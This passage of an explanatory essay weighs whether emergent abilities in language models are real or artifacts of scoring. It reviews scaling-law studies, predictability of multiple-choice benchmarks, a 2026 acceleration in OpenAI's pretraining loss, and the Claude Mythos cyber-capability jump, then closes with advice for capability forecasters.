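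The Qwen experiment shows that learning an answer format can be all-or-nothing, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. The versions that scored near 0% on four-option questions did much worse than guessing because they had not learned to answer with one of the options. The 80 versions also shared most of their starting parameters, so they can't show how much separately trained large models would differ.

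Format is unlikely to explain everything Du and colleagues found. They tested RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark with a multiple-choice format similar to MMLU's, and performance improved from the start. They suggest MMLU had a threshold because its questions are harder.

### Which version of the claim survives

Some recent evidence for real jumps is much less convincing. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare, one character at a time. Across five seeds, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, with the sharpest changes around epochs 230 to 250, while the loss fell smoothly. They argue that this can't be a measurement artifact because several of their statistics changed together.

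But these statistics all depend on sorting words into correct and incorrect, and one wrong character is usually enough to make a word incorrect. The mirage argument predicts that an all-or-nothing measure like this will jump while the loss falls smoothly. Hong and Hong also varied only the length of training, so their experiment can't show what happens as models grow.

Berti and colleagues describe two other studies with opposite findings. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 12 benchmarks using results from thousands of published models and found no sharp jumps. However, a smooth curve fitted to models from many developers could hide jumps in individual families, much as an average over seeds can. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a critical model size, or a critical share of biographies in the mix, the models memorised almost nothing from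 the biographies. The loss on text held back from training also changed abruptly, so harsh scoring can't explain the jump.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing claims of emergence by changing the metric, the selection of questions and the prompts, and by looking for gradual changes inside the model. Changing the metric alone rules out the strong version of the mirage claim, that all jumps are artifacts of scoring, because some abrupt changes also appear in the loss. The weak version, that some published jumps are artifacts, still holds. The best evidence for it is GPT-3's arithmetic, where the jump disappeared when the researchers rescored the same answers.

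## What the argument means for forecasting capability jumps

In May 2023, Schaeffer drew a reassuring conclusion from the mirage paper. He told Stanford HAI that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

### What a forecast needs

To see an ability coming, a forecaster has to get from the size of a future model to what that model will do. This takes four predictions:

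1. the loss that a model of that size will reach
2. the probability that a model with that loss will give to right answers on a particular task
3. the score that those probabilities will produce
4. what a model with that score can do outside the test

The mirage paper is mainly about how probabilities turn into scores. It makes a good case that steady improvement produced the steep rises in scores on GPT-3's arithmetic and a few LaMDA tasks. But it assumes that loss on a task falls smoothly, and it does not examine what a score means for real use. Schaeffer's 2023 claim needs all four predictions to work, so it goes well beyond the paper's evidence.

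Tianshi Li objected that nobody could use the paper to predict which metrics would jump or when. She told Quanta Magazine that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". She has a point, because the Stanford researchers explained jumps that others had already reported, which is easier than predicting new ones. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told the magazine he hoped the paper would encourage researchers to build "a science of prediction".

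Schaeffer later sounded less certain. In *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), an Imbue podcast interview, he said "the jury is definitely still out" on whether the abrupt changes come from the models or from the way people test them. He said the paper's biggest lesson was that forecasters have to consider together how models improve, which metric is used and how much test data is available.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

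By then, Schaeffer, Koyejo, Miranda and six others had tried to find out where predictability gets lost. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024), they tested five families of openly available models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

For each question, they measured how closely several quantities followed the computing power used to train a model. They started with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer out of everything it could write. Next, they calculated the correct answer's share of the total probability the model gave to the listed choices. Finally, they looked at accuracy.

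On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between log-likelihood and computing power was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers restricted the probabilities to the listed choices. Accuracy correlated even less with computing power. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The reason is that the probabilities of the wrong choices change with scale too. Here is an invented question with one right answer and three wrong ones:

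| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of each other wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Right answer's share among the four | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The probability of the right answer doubles at each step, so it is easy to forecast. But the medium model gives one wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, so it gets the question wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the right answer's probability would not have been enough to predict this error.

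The Brier score is no easier to predict than accuracy, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong choices. In the real data, switching from the right answer's share of the probability to the Brier score made little or no difference to the correlations. This qualifies one of the mirage paper's main results, that rescoring LaMDA with the Brier score removed the jumps, because a metric can be continuous and still be hard to predict.

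Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out when a benchmark averages over many questions. They suggest predicting the probability of every wrong choice on every question. This would be difficult, because two models that give the right answer the same probability can differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they give to a wrong one.

The study explains well why scores on single questions are erratic, but it is weaker evidence that scores on whole benchmarks are unpredictable. The researchers measured correlations among existing models and did not try to forecast a larger model's score. They also cite earlier work that found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of benchmarks.

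However, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that clean overall trends can hide differences between the groups being averaged. A forecaster could predict the average well and still miss the one dangerous ability they were worried about.

### Predicting which abilities come next

Knowing the order in which abilities will arrive would help even if nobody can say when each one will. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which ten models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, learned 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals.

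The researchers tested saved copies of each model from different points in training and noted when it first passed 80% accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to text, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. Over the 45 possible pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 54 of 76 cases, models passed 80% on a combined task no earlier than on its parts.

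This partly answers Li's objection. If a new model has learned the tasks that usually come before multistep arithmetic, its developers have a reason to start testing for multistep arithmetic. But the timing varied from model to model, and the experiment followed models through training instead of comparing final models of different sizes. The shared order also depended on using a fixed pass mark. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached a certain fraction of its own best score.

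They also predicted how accuracy on combined tasks would change during training, using the model's internal activity to find similar tasks. The predictions explained roughly 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method isn't a forecast, because it estimates accuracy at each point in training from the model's accuracy on other tasks at the same point. It also needs examples that the model has answered correctly. It could therefore reduce the amount of testing needed, but it can't predict an ability that no model has yet shown.

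Koyejo's group has recently taken a different approach, based on the statistics behind school exams. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, estimate a model's ability separately from the difficulty of each question:

chance of a right answer = σ(d × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, and d measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. They found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. A forecaster can therefore extend that line from small models to a larger one, then use the formula to get that model's expected score.

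The formula also shows that a score jumps more sharply when d is larger. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 2, and three models have abilities of 0, 2 and 4. If d is 1, their chances of getting it right are 12%, 50% and 88%. If d is 3, they are 0.2%, 50% and 99.8%. The models improve by equal steps in both cases, but the second case would look like an emergent ability on a graph.

Truong and colleagues tested the method on 6,612 saved copies of models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of data. They tried to predict from smaller models which mixtures would give the best benchmark scores at 1 billion parameters, using only 50 questions per benchmark for each new model. Their method did as well as or better than the usual ones on seven of ten benchmarks. It found no useful trend on the other three, which they blame on questions that were too similar to tell models apart.

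Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) suggests that the method could save millions of dollars in training costs. The method directly reduces only the cost of testing, since developers still have to train the small models. In the same article, Koyejo says that leading developers "gambled and bet the farm" on scaling laws before anyone had proved them, and that the gamble happened to work.

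The method is least useful for the abilities people most want to be warned about. As its authors acknowledge, it needs question difficulties worked out from earlier models' answers, so it only suits established benchmarks. If every model so far has failed a question, forecasters know it is hard but not how hard.

### When progress itself speeds up

The graphs in the mirage paper show performance against scale, whereas many forecasts are about dates. Progress can speed up over time even if performance improves smoothly with scale, because developers may suddenly use more computing power or find better training methods. Rescoring the same answers with a metric that gives partial credit should remove a jump caused by the scoring, but not a real change in the rate of progress.

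Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 showed its models' pretraining loss falling faster than before. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and OpenAI had measured the loss on code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 of the models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

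Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the bend in the curve, but other measurement problems might. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the shape of the curve. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, but it did so with GPT-4o in 2024, well before the bend.

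The bend may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and benefited from two years of research at once. If so, the bend reflects OpenAI's schedule more than any change in how models learn. Anyone who had extended the earlier line would still have been wrong, and a scaling law would not have helped without a forecast of what OpenAI was about to do.

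OpenAI's figures also count against inferring abilities from loss. By Mowshowitz's reading, pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

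Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The mirage paper did not test how a model's abilities change with this stage, or with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, that companies use loss to set common limits on their models. A company that kept to such a limit could still make its models much more capable.

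The opposite mismatch may also occur. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the trend in OpenAI's loss has bent, but two broad indices of capability have not bent with it. According to the Swedish site, METR tentatively explains this by differences in how well models use extra output tokens.

Different measures of capability can also show different trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. But one of its four measures, a test that gives models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

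The timing also differs between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. He suggests that both changes may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. On this reading, a forecaster who saw the industry speed up in 2024 was mostly seeing OpenAI's progress.

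### The case of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and called it a leap forward in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Epoch AI checked this claim in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), so a forecaster extending that trend would have expected this level of skill around November instead of April.

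Harsh scoring is unlikely to be the main cause. ExploitGym gives a model credit only if it takes full control of the program it attacks, but ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for partial progress, and another test counts the steps completed in a simulated attack. Mythos Preview made big gains on all three. Partial credit is still much coarser than a token probability, so these results can't show whether the underlying improvement was smooth.

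In this case, poor measurement hid a jump. Mythos Preview at first looked similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because some testers had used an early version and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks. The gap became clear when researchers used harder tests.

The evidence is much less clear for finding weaknesses than for exploiting them. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so more searching may explain some of the increase. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores would not have shown how useful the model would be to curl's maintainers.

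The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's article *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Over a year, the first rate would multiply capabilities by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and it was unclear whether they had started a new one.

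### What forecasters can do

The mirage paper's most useful advice is to track a continuous measure alongside the score that people care about. On a multiple-choice test, researchers should record the probability the model assigns to every option, including the wrong ones. On a long task, they can count the steps the model completes. Neither measure helps much with forecasting until someone shows that it predicts the final score, which was Jason Wei's condition for taking such measures seriously.

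Tests also need enough attempts to detect rare successes. A model that fails 100 independent attempts could still have a success rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. This matters for hacking, where an attacker may be able to try thousands of times and need only one success.

The questions must also be hard enough, or a large improvement in the most capable models will not show in their scores. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

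The best way to check a forecasting method is to predict the score of a larger model that wasn't used to fit it, and to record the prediction and a margin of error before testing that model. Hu and colleagues' prediction for HumanEval was very close to the actual result, but few of the methods described here have faced a comparable test on the largest models. Forecasters should repeat the test whenever developers change how they train models, and state which tools, how many attempts and how much spending the forecast assumes.
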